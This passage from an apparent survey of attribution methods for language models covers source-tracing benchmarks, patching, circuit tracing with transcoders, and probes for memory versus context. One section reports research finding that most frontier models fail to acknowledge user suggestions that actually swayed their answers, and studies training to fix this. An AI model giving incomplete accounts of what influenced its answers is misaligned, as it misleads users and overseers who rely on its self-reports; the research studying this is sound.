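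The benchmark is better evidence about where information came from than about what influenced the model. AI models drew the reference maps, and people reviewed a sample and settled the cases where no two models agreed. Tang and colleagues say that the maps are not a record of the model's internal causes. Text similarity, which uses nothing from inside the model, reached a source recall of 76.5% on TauBench when Tokengeist applied it recursively. In most of the tests, the model that supplied the attention weights hadn't written the conversation. Recursion also helped when each model traced conversations it had written itself, though that test included only claims whose full chain of sources survived when the model rewrote the assistant's turns.

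### Asking the model what it relied on

Tracing influence would be much simpler if a model could report its own sources. *Did the Model Use That?* tests whether models can do this, using trivia questions accompanied by a user's suggested answer. The model must end each response with a line naming any information its answer relied on, or "none". The researchers then ask the question four more times without the suggestion. They count the suggestion as influential if the original answer matches it and at most one of the four new answers does. They count it as non-influential if the original answer doesn't match it, or if at least three of the new answers do match it. They leave out the remaining cases.

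*Did the Model Use That?* found that nine of eleven frontier models credited an influential suggestion only 1% to 31% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10% of cases and GPT-6.1-sol in 17%. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions, but also 65% of non-influential ones.

The researchers then trained four smaller models on their own responses. They left the reasoning and the answer as they were and corrected only the final line, using the results of the removal test. The error rates on new questions changed as follows:

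| Model | Omissions, before → after | False attributions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

Two of the models now make more false attributions, but all four have a better balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions. For Qwen3-8B it rose from 0.49, about chance, to 0.86. Training the same model on randomly shuffled final lines left it at 0.50, so the gain didn't come from learning the format. Training the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning gave a balanced accuracy of 0.74 for the reasoning, but the final line stayed at 0.50.

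These totals make the task look easier than it is, because any reader could score between 0.76 and 0.89 by crediting the suggestion whenever the answer matches it. Cases where the answer matches the suggestion are more informative, because the model might have given that answer anyway. On these cases, Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.77.

Training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and answers from another AI. The skill carried over to some other kinds of information but not all:

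- For answers placed in a tag before the question, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.51 to 0.75, although the gain was only 0.04 when the researchers reworded the tag.
- For passages that argue for a false answer, written by a language model for another benchmark, it improved from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.
- For notes in the system prompt, it barely changed (0.62 to 0.63).
- With two conflicting pieces of information, it improved from 0.64 to 0.75, but both Qwen models credited another AI's answer in fewer than a tenth of the cases where it was the influential piece.

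Training on user suggestions alone made Qwen3-8B worse at reporting the influence of tool outputs, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53. The model seems to have learned to report either the user's suggestion as an influence or no influence at all.

A model can accurately report what influenced its answer without observing its own processing. It might have learned, for instance, that suggestions tend to affect answers to obscure questions. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) therefore separates whether a self-report is accurate from whether the process it describes caused the report. The removal test checks only accuracy, which is enough for a user who wants to know whether the model's agreement is independent evidence.

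Removal can also guide the citations that a model attaches to its statements. *SelfCite* (2025) has the model propose several sets of citations for a statement $r$ and keeps the set $E$ with the highest reward:

$$\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

This is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, computed with log-probabilities. Because the reward needs no human labels, it can also serve as a training signal. For the two grant documents that give the same deadline, citing one gives a reward of $\log 0.90 - \log 0.90 = 0$, while citing both gives $\log 0.92 - \log 0.05 \approx 2.9$. The reward therefore favours citing both copies, each of which leave-one-out would score near zero. However, it does little to discourage citing an irrelevant third document, because adding one hardly changes either term.

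## How is influence traced through the model's internal components?

Scores for sentences measure influence without identifying which parts of the model carried it. To find those parts, researchers change the output of one attention head or MLP layer while everything else runs as usual. The standard technique is activation patching, which copies a component's activation (the vector it produces on a given prompt) from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

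### Patching one component at a time

Take the prompt "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Alice". Patching needs a second prompt with the same number of tokens but without the information of interest. Changing the second "Bob" to "Carol" works, because nothing then tells the model which of the first two names to prefer. The measure is the logit of "Alice" minus the logit of "Bob". With invented figures, the three runs look like this:

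1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and the logit difference is 3.0.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes the "Carol" prompt, and the difference is 0. The software stores the output of every component.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the original prompt again, but one attention head's output comes from the corrupted run. The difference is now 2.4.

The patch removed 0.6 of the 3.0 difference, or 20%. Patching in this direction tests necessity, or how much the model's preference depends on the information the head carries about this prompt. The reverse patch puts the head's clean output into the corrupted run. Suppose that raises the difference from 0 to 1.8, or 60% of the clean value. This tests sufficiency, or how much of the preference the head can restore by itself.

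The two results can differ for the same reason that leave-one-out undervalued the two grant documents. If two heads can do the same job, removing one has little effect, even though either would be enough alone. If a later layer instead needs the outputs of both heads together, removing either one destroys the preference, and restoring only one has no effect.

Both tests find only components whose output differs between the two prompts. A component that detects when a name should come next has the same output in both, so patching it changes nothing. Replacing its output with zeros would reveal its role, but may put the model in a state that never occurs normally.

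Patching can also test a whole circuit. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, run the model on the clean prompt but feed corrupted activations through every connection outside the circuit. If the full model scores $b$ on clean prompts and $b'$ on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores $m$, its faithfulness is

$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

A circuit that keeps a logit difference of 2.4 in our example has a faithfulness of 0.8. Faithfulness is a test of sufficiency, so a circuit can pass it while leaving out components that work against the right answer.

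### Estimating patches with gradients

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components, and patching each one takes a separate run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For a single component $c$, the formula in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) is

$$\hat e_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

where $a_c(x)$ and $a_c(x')$ are the component's clean and corrupted activations, and $L$ is the number we care about, such as the logit difference. This is gradient times input with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores connections in the same way, using the gradient at the input of the receiving component. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many connections there are.

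EAP inherits the problem with flat outputs. An extreme case arises if $L$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from its clean one. At the clean prompt the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and EAP gives every connection a score of zero. Hanna and colleagues therefore combined EAP with integrated gradients. If $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, EAP-IG averages the gradient over $m$ blends of them:

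$$\hat e_c^{\,\text{IG}} = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

They found that $m = 5$ was enough. EAP and EAP-IG both require a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out. Such a prompt is easy to write for a sentence with names to swap, but often not for an ordinary request to an assistant.

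Hanna and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the patching effects, and EAP's correlation was lower. EAP-IG's advantage was mostly on the few connections that matter. Over all the connections, most of which are close to irrelevant, EAP's ranking was closer to that of real patching.

The methods differed greatly on subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections. The other methods gave a high score to the connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, which the task depends on. On name completion, however, circuits from either gradient method levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when $L$ was based on the logit difference, while circuits from real patching soon passed 0.8.

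### When later components compensate

Suppose the head in our example adds 1.8 to the logit difference directly, and a later head adds 0.2. Patching the first head removes its 1.8, but the later head then adds 1.4. The logit difference therefore falls by only 0.6, a third of the first head's direct contribution in the clean run.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. For each layer, they measured how much its output added directly to the logit of the most likely token. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. They had expected it to be at least as large, because the replacement should also disrupt later layers.

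In one example, removing the attention output of layer 18 increased the contribution of the attention heads in layer 20. Some late MLP layers normally lower the leading token's score, and they lowered it less after the removal. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network and might be expected to encourage backups.

The name "self-repair" suggests that a component detects damage and switches on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied four models that judged statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied that signal gradually instead of deleting it. Their scale $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they carry the signal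 for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component $r$ is close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −1, the component lowers the correct verdict's margin by 0.5 in the intact model and raises it by 0.5 once the signal is gone. Ablating the signal therefore raises the component's contribution by 1.0, even though the component follows the same rule in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

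Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the responses halfway between those values with a median error of 9% of each component's range. All the candidates had output weights that favour or suppress words for truth or falsity, so these proportions don't describe the models as a whole. In GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach were counterweights.

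This explanation is simpler than a repair mechanism, and the held-out predictions support it. Even so, ablation still doesn't measure contribution. The 0.6 figure correctly describes what would happen without the first head, but the head contributed 1.8 in the clean run.

### Building an attribution graph

Patching can show that a head matters without showing what information it carried. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic addressed this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) by describing a model's computation on one prompt as a graph of features. They studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

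The first step is to replace the MLP layers. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to produce the same output as an MLP layer from the same input. It has far more units than the layer has neurons, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero on any given token. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used the units as features, since each tends to respond to something recognisable. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature can also write to the outputs of later MLP layers:

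$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ contains the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the estimate of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the error in $\hat y^\ell$ plus a penalty on active features. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

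Replacing the 18-layer model's MLPs with the largest CLT preserved the most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy prompts don't inflate the figure. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

The substitute disagrees with the model half the time, so it can't explain a particular answer until the second step corrects it for the prompt under study. At each token and layer, the software adds back the difference between the MLP's real output and the CLT's estimate. This difference appears in the graph as an error node, which feeds into later nodes but has no inputs. The software also holds the attention patterns and the divisors in the rescaling steps at their original values. These corrections guarantee that the corrected model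 gives exactly the original output, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

With these quantities fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. If $a_s$ is the strength of a source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every route from it to the target through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

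Suppose two features have strengths of 2 and 3, and their weights to a target are 0.5 and −0.2. They contribute 1.0 and −0.6 to the target. Each contribution is an edge, and the sum of all the target's incoming edges is its total input before its threshold is applied.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step prunes the graph. It measures each node's influence on the output over all paths, as CAGE does for sentences, but takes the absolute values of negative edges instead of setting them to zero. By default, it keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges.

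### From "Digital Analytics Group" to "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model had to build the acronym from the words.

Three features are active on the token "Digital", each responding to the word in different spellings and contexts. Attention heads carry their output to the end of the prompt, where it activates features that promote "D" as the first missing letter. "Analytics" does the same for "A" as the second letter, and "Group" for "G" as the third. The "D" and "A" features feed others that promote "DA" followed by another letter, and these feed features for the whole token "DAG", which raise its logit. Each word also affects the logit directly through attention alone, and separate features indicate that the text is in an acronym that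 already has its "N".

Ameisen and colleagues grouped similar features by hand and tested the groups in the original model. They set each feature in a group to the negative of its normal value and measured the effect on the other groups. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" features, as the graph predicts. Suppressing the group for "A" in the second place barely affected the output until the researchers increased the strength of the suppression fivefold. That group contained only one feature, compared with six in the group for "D".

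*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that removing a single CLT feature had no effect in most cases. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect when removed alone.

Passing these group tests is weaker evidence than it seems. The experiments hold attention patterns fixed, so a direct edge between two features is almost certain to pass. Ameisen and colleagues also chose, for each group, the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output. They explain that the informative result is whether an effect continues along the path from "Digital" through "DA" to the final token.

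Broader tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Applying the same disturbance to the corrected substitute and the original model produced changes one layer later with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The agreement weakened with each further layer, especially in the size of the changes.

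The simplified diagrams are harder to assess than the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues don't measure how much of the behaviour a diagram accounts for, because the diagrams leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same problem in earlier work by Samuel Marks and colleagues, where the circuits small enough to interpret had a faithfulness of 0.21.

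### How much comes from error nodes

Influence on the output starts either at the prompt's tokens or at error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at tokens. The completeness score, which is more lenient, is the average share of each node's inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, with influential nodes weighted more heavily.

On one prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the answer entered at points that the graph can't explain. The CLT's reconstruction error is much smaller than 39%, but error accumulates at each layer along a path. On the same prompt, transcoders that each cover a single layer had a completeness score of 0.78 and a replacement score of 0.37.

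Pruning a graph increases the part it leaves unexplained. For another acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87. The default pruning setting gave a graph with 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and a smaller graph with 27 nodes had a completeness of 0.58.

The method fails outright on some prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written in scrambled letters, for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its source.

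### Why did the model look there?

Fixing the attention patterns lets the graph show what information moved between tokens, but not why the heads moved it. Consider this prompt, which Haiku completes with "Sally":

> I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt

The original graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", which a reader could have guessed, but doesn't show why the heads attended to that token. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem, since the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter "B" without showing how the model identified the right option.

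Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published an extension in July 2025. Before softmax, a head's attention score is a product of two vectors, a query computed at the current token and a key computed at the earlier one. If each token's residual stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

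The $a_i$ and $u_i$ are the strengths and directions of the features at the current token, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are those at the earlier token, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix of the head. The method also records how much each head contributed to each edge, so researchers know which heads to examine.

For "Aunt Sally", the pairs show two stages. At the first "Sally", heads attend to a title before a name and copy the information that "Sally" is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general, and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the relevant heads, Haiku predicted generic names for an aunt instead.

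They had to do this in 3% to 10% of the heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect the difference comes from the compensation McGrath and colleagues described, with later heads attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop.

Kamath and colleagues also used the extension to study how Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and another set when it didn't. Swapping "yellow" for "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished correct from incorrect sums. Surprisingly, the researchers found no clear evidence that Haiku recalled the fruit's colour and compared it with the one in the question.

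*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had already split attention scores into feature pairs in GPT-2 small. In its example, the model completes a second "Web" with "M" because "WebM" appeared earlier in the input. The largest contributions to the attention score came from pairing a "Web" feature at the current token with a "previous token was Web" feature at the earlier "M".

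Softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all the others, so a head may attend to "Sally" partly because other tokens scored low. The method still cannot identify such causes automatically. To separate the heads, Kamath and colleagues also replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the residual stream at each layer instead of imitating the MLPs. This creates a second limit, because influence through the MLPs is no longer linear and the edges that pass through them may apply only very close to the prompt being studied.

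### Only the features that were active

An edge's value is the strength of a feature multiplied by a weight, so every edge from an inactive feature is zero. A graph can therefore list only hundreds of features out of millions, but it leaves out features whose suppression affected the output. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names suppress, and their inactivity helps explain why it answers a question about Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

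For the same reason, one graph is a poor guide to other prompts. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Even a feature that is active on two prompts can have different effects on each, because the attention patterns that carry its output differ.

The virtual weights between features don't depend on the prompt. But many of the largest are interference weights between features that are never active together, and filtering them out requires statistics on which features are active together.

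Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare an attribution graph to a record of one execution of a program. The graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. They also warn that transcoders can break up the geometry of a model's representations. For example, other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition show a collection of lookup features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

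### Replications and a bias towards shortcuts

Lindsey and colleagues report that several groups have rebuilt the method for smaller open models and reproduced many of the original findings. Given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma-2-2B activated features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin", and there was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the graphs to Gemma-3-4b-it, which also accepts images. But many of the replicated graphs had too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important paths.

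The replications also showed that matching the model's output more closely doesn't guarantee a better graph. Lindsey and colleagues trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to match the model's output distribution. The KL divergence from the original improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* makes a more basic criticism. It shows, in a small logical model whose workings are known, that a CLT can represent a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps.

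An invented example shows why. Suppose a model reports whether an odd number of three switches, A, B and C, are on. Its first layer determines whether exactly one of A and B is on, and its second layer combines the result with C. A CLT could follow the same two steps. With only A on, a first-layer feature for "A without B" and a second-layer feature for "exactly one of A and B, without C" would be active. But the CLT could instead have a separate first-layer feature for each combination of switches, such as "only A is on", that writes the correct output of both layers. That version reproduces both layers perfectly with at most one feature active at a time, so the penalty on active features can favour it. The graph would then go from the switches to the answer without showing the intermediate result as a step.

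Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar in their own graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, which the CLT merged into features in the first layer. This made the graph easier to follow but hid how Copenhagen and Denmark features alternately reinforced each other. They acknowledge that if this alternation also occurs in the original model, the CLT's account is unfaithful.

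Interventions can reveal a missing step only if someone thinks to test for it. In the switch example, changing the first layer's result would change the second layer's output in the real model but not in the CLT's version, yet a researcher would see no reason in the graph to try this. Building a second graph with single-layer transcoders is one way to look for such steps, but its paths are longer and, on the "telephone" prompt, its replacement score is much lower.

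## What happens to attribution when the model already knows the answer?

In the Louvre example, suppose the model gives "1793" a probability of 0.98 with the sentence that states the date and 0.96 without it. The sentence's leave-one-out effect is $\log 0.98 - \log 0.96 \approx 0.02$. A sentence about the museum's ticket prices could get the same score. A low score can therefore mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that it repeats something the model learned in training.

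The two grant documents also repeated each other, but the Shapley value could split the credit between them because it considers contexts that contain neither. A copy of a fact in the weights, however, is present in every run, so changing the context never removes it. If the Louvre sentence is the only source, its Shapley value in plain probabilities is 0.98 − 0.96 = 0.02.

Trinh and colleagues give the example of a question about pandas, a Python data library. A retrieved page correctly explains that a certain command works in version 1, but the model may already know this, in which case the page gets a low score. A system that discards low-scoring passages would then remove the evidence a user needs to check the answer.

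### Teaching a model the answer

Developers rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to know which facts a model has already learned. In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the knowledge themselves. They fine-tuned LLaMA 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity documents and compared each model with its base version. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions asked without context from 42.2% to 76.6% for LLaMA 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

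Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with a context made from six passages, three from the fine-tuning documents and three from documents held out of fine-tuning. To choose them, the researchers searched each collection using the question and its correct answer, had GPT-4o rate ten candidates for relevance, and kept the best three. GPT-4o then rewrote the six shuffled passages as one continuous document, with markers to show where each came from.

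The labels are not clear-cut because they record only whether a passage was in the fine-tuning documents, and the base models' original training data may have included some of the held-out material.

The researchers applied ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley, all described earlier, and judged the rankings by whether the model chose the right answer rather than by its probability. Let $A_{\text{none}}$ and $A_{\text{full}}$ be the base model's accuracy with no context and with all six passages. Let $A_{\text{top}}$ be its accuracy with only the $k$ highest-scoring passages, and $A_{\text{rest}}$ its accuracy with those passages removed. Then

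$$\text{utility} = \frac{A_{\text{top}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{removal impact} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{rest}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

Utility measures sufficiency and removal impact measures necessity. Suppose accuracy is 42% with no context, 50% with all the passages, 46% with only the top passage, and 47% with all the passages except that one. Utility is (46 − 42)/(50 − 42) = 0.5, and removal impact is (50 − 47)/(50 − 42) = 0.375. Their geometric mean, here 0.43, is the base-model context attribution score (BCS).

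Another measure, cross-model consistency, compares a method's ranking of the six passages on the base model with its ranking on the fine-tuned one. It uses rank-biased overlap:

$$\text{RBO} = (1-\rho)\sum_{d} \rho^{\,d-1} o_d$$

where $o_d$ is the share of the top $d$ passages that the two rankings have in common. With $\rho = 0.5$, the top passage alone gets half the weight, the top two a quarter, and so on. Identical rankings score about 1. The results were as follows:

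| Method | LLaMA 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.31 on average, so these scores reflect even less agreement than they appear to. After LLaMA 3 8B learned the material, the methods' rankings were only slightly more alike than random orderings would be.

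It is harder to say how much of this came from the new knowledge. If several passages have nearly equal scores, a small change in the model can reorder them, and ContextCite's random deletions also add noise. Running each method twice on the base model or fine-tuning on unrelated documents would be useful controls, but Trinh and colleagues report neither.

Their evidence about the size of the scores is more direct. After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downwards, as expected if the model needed the passages less. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, and they depend on similarity between internal states rather than on the probability of the response.

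### How large was the gain from context?

Utility and removal impact both divide by the base model's gain from having the full context, so if that gain is small, a few answers can change the results a great deal. Trinh and colleagues don't report accuracy with the full context, but on LLaMA 3 8B, every utility and removal-impact value they publish for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM is a multiple of one eighth, after rounding. This pattern would appear if the whole gain were eight questions, or eight percentage points in figures rounded to whole points. With a gain of eight questions, one changed answer would move a ratio by 0.125.

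The clue isn't conclusive, because TokenShapley's values don't fit fractions with a denominator of 8, although the gain should be the same for every method. The values for Qwen3-8B all fit a denominator of 43, so the gain there may have been larger.

One result on LLaMA 3 8B also looks like noise. Removing TracLLM's top passage eliminated 75% of the model's gain from context, but removing the top two eliminated only 38%. Removing the second passage can help if it was misleading, but a difference of three questions would explain the result equally well. TracLLM had the best BCS in seven of the nine combinations of model and $k$, which is better evidence than any one of these values.

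### Which passages did the model already know?

The researchers also tested whether the scores could distinguish passages in the fine-tuning documents from held-out ones. They used only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without context and the base model got wrong. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, they labelled a passage as new if it received at least a sixth of the total positive score, and as already known otherwise. For ContextCite and TracLLM, they compared each passage's score with how well the model could produce the response without context.

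Each group contains half the passages, so guessing would be right half the time. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on LLaMA 3 8B. The choice of cutoff doesn't explain the failure, because on the two smaller models the scores did no better than chance at any cutoff.

The selection of questions makes this result less surprising. If the fine-tuned model can answer without any context, it doesn't need the held-out passages either. Removing a passage from either group should then change little, so the scores would barely differ between the groups. The test shows that a low removal score can't be used to label what the model has learned, but it doesn't show that the methods measured the effect of removal incorrectly.

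### Is the low score a mistake?

Arguably, none of this is a failure of attribution. A removal score measures the text's effect on the output, not the model's knowledge, so if the model would have written "1793" anyway, 0.02 is the correct score for the Louvre sentence.

The objection applies especially to the consistency measure. Trinh and colleagues hold that a passage that contributes to an answer should keep its rank even if the model has since learned the same material. But fine-tuning can change how much the model depends on each passage, so a method that reported the same ranking before and after could be wrong about one of the two models. Consistency alone also doesn't show that a method is good. TokenShapley had the most consistent rankings on both smaller models, yet removing its top passage from LLaMA 3 8B's context eliminated only 6% of the gain.

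Their criticism is stronger when it concerns how people use the scores. For example, SelfCite's removal-based reward for citing the Louvre sentence would be only about 0.02, so training would barely encourage the model to cite the text that lets a reader check the date. A separate check of whether the cited text supports the answer would avoid this.

Whether the model drew on the passage or on its memory is a separate question. BCS avoids this question by measuring how useful the passage is to the base model, which hasn't been fine-tuned. This doesn't show how the fine-tuned model reached its answer, so researchers have looked in the model's internal activity for signs of which source it used.

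### Probes for memory and context

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the context. To get reliable labels, they built AttriWiki, a dataset in which each answer should be available from only one of these sources.

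They started with 20,000 Wikipedia pages and chose up to three names from each passage. To test whether the model could produce each name without seeing it, they prompted it with a dialogue, a direct question and an unfinished passage. If the model produced the name in any of these tests, they counted it as known and deleted every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If the model failed all three, they left the name in the passage, so the model had to read it there. A cue such as "The battle is called" prompted the model to give the name. This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

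The main probe takes a weighted average of the vectors $h_\ell$ from all the layers at the first generated token and applies a linear classifier:

$$p(\text{memory}) = \sigma\Big(w^\top \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell h_\ell + b\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets $w$, $b$ and the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$. On new AttriWiki passages, its macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives both classes equal weight, was 0.91 to 0.92. Classifiers that saw only the text reached 0.65 to 0.67, so wording gives away part of the answer but not most of it.

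The probe also had accuracies between 0.92 and nearly 1 on two other sets of questions. But every question in one set came with a passage containing the answer, and the questions in the other set came with no passage. A probe that merely detected whether the prompt contained a passage could have scored well on both.

Brink and colleagues therefore ran further controls:

- They paired questions the model could answer from memory with unrelated passages. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it doesn't simply detect that a passage is present.
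- They gave the model questions it could answer either from memory or from the passage. The probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the context, so it doesn't simply detect that the model knows the fact.
- They used unrelated passages that happened to contain the answer's exact words. The probe's accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B fell to 72.4%, and that of a more complex, nonlinear probe fell to 54.1%, close to chance.

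Brink and colleagues take the 87.1% to mean that models usually rely on the context when both sources are available. That may be true, but the figure comes from the probe, and no independent evidence shows which source the models used. The exact-words control is a reason for caution, because if the answer's words can cause the probe to err when they appear in an unrelated passage, they may also push it towards "context" when they appear in a relevant one.

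Questions whose context contradicts the model's memory offer a firmer check, because the answer itself shows which of the two the model used. On these questions, the probe's macro-F1 was between 0.77 and 0.81, higher than that of an earlier probe by Zineddine Tighidet and colleagues that was trained on such conflicts. The newer probe did badly on some subjects that AttriWiki hardly covers, scoring only 0.37 on Mistral-7B for questions about which company owns a product.

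The model also made more mistakes when the probe indicated that it was relying on the wrong source. Errors were up to about 70% more common if the probe indicated context when the passage was irrelevant and the model needed its memory, and about 30% more common if it indicated memory when the model needed the passage. This doesn't prove that using the wrong source caused the errors, since a difficult question might lead to both. Many answers were wrong even when the probe indicated the appropriate source.

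Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation to each answer, but each model needs its own probe. The probe labels the answer as a whole, so it doesn't show which of several passages the model used. It also doesn't show whether a passage with a score of 0.02 is irrelevant or just redundant.

### Detecting documents from pretraining

Computational Reality Monitoring, which Yu and colleagues introduced in May 2026, looks for traces of a document's presence in the model's original training data. The software runs the model with and without the document in its context. At each selected layer $\ell$, it takes the difference between the two internal vectors at the last token and measures how far that difference extends along a chosen direction $v_\ell$:

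$$\text{shift}_\ell = (h_\ell^{\text{with}} - h_\ell^{\text{without}})^\top v_\ell$$

A classifier then uses these shifts and a few comparisons of the two outputs to predict whether the document was in the training data.

The main tests used Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 as training documents and passages from after February 2018 as new ones. Across nine models, the AUC was between 0.71 and 0.95. The AUC is the probability that a random training document gets a higher score than a random new one, so 0.5 is chance. Methods based on the probability the model assigns to the text reached at most 0.60. The paper's figures aren't fully consistent, since the AUC for Llama-3.1-8B on this dataset is 0.778 in the main results and 0.957 in later comparisons.

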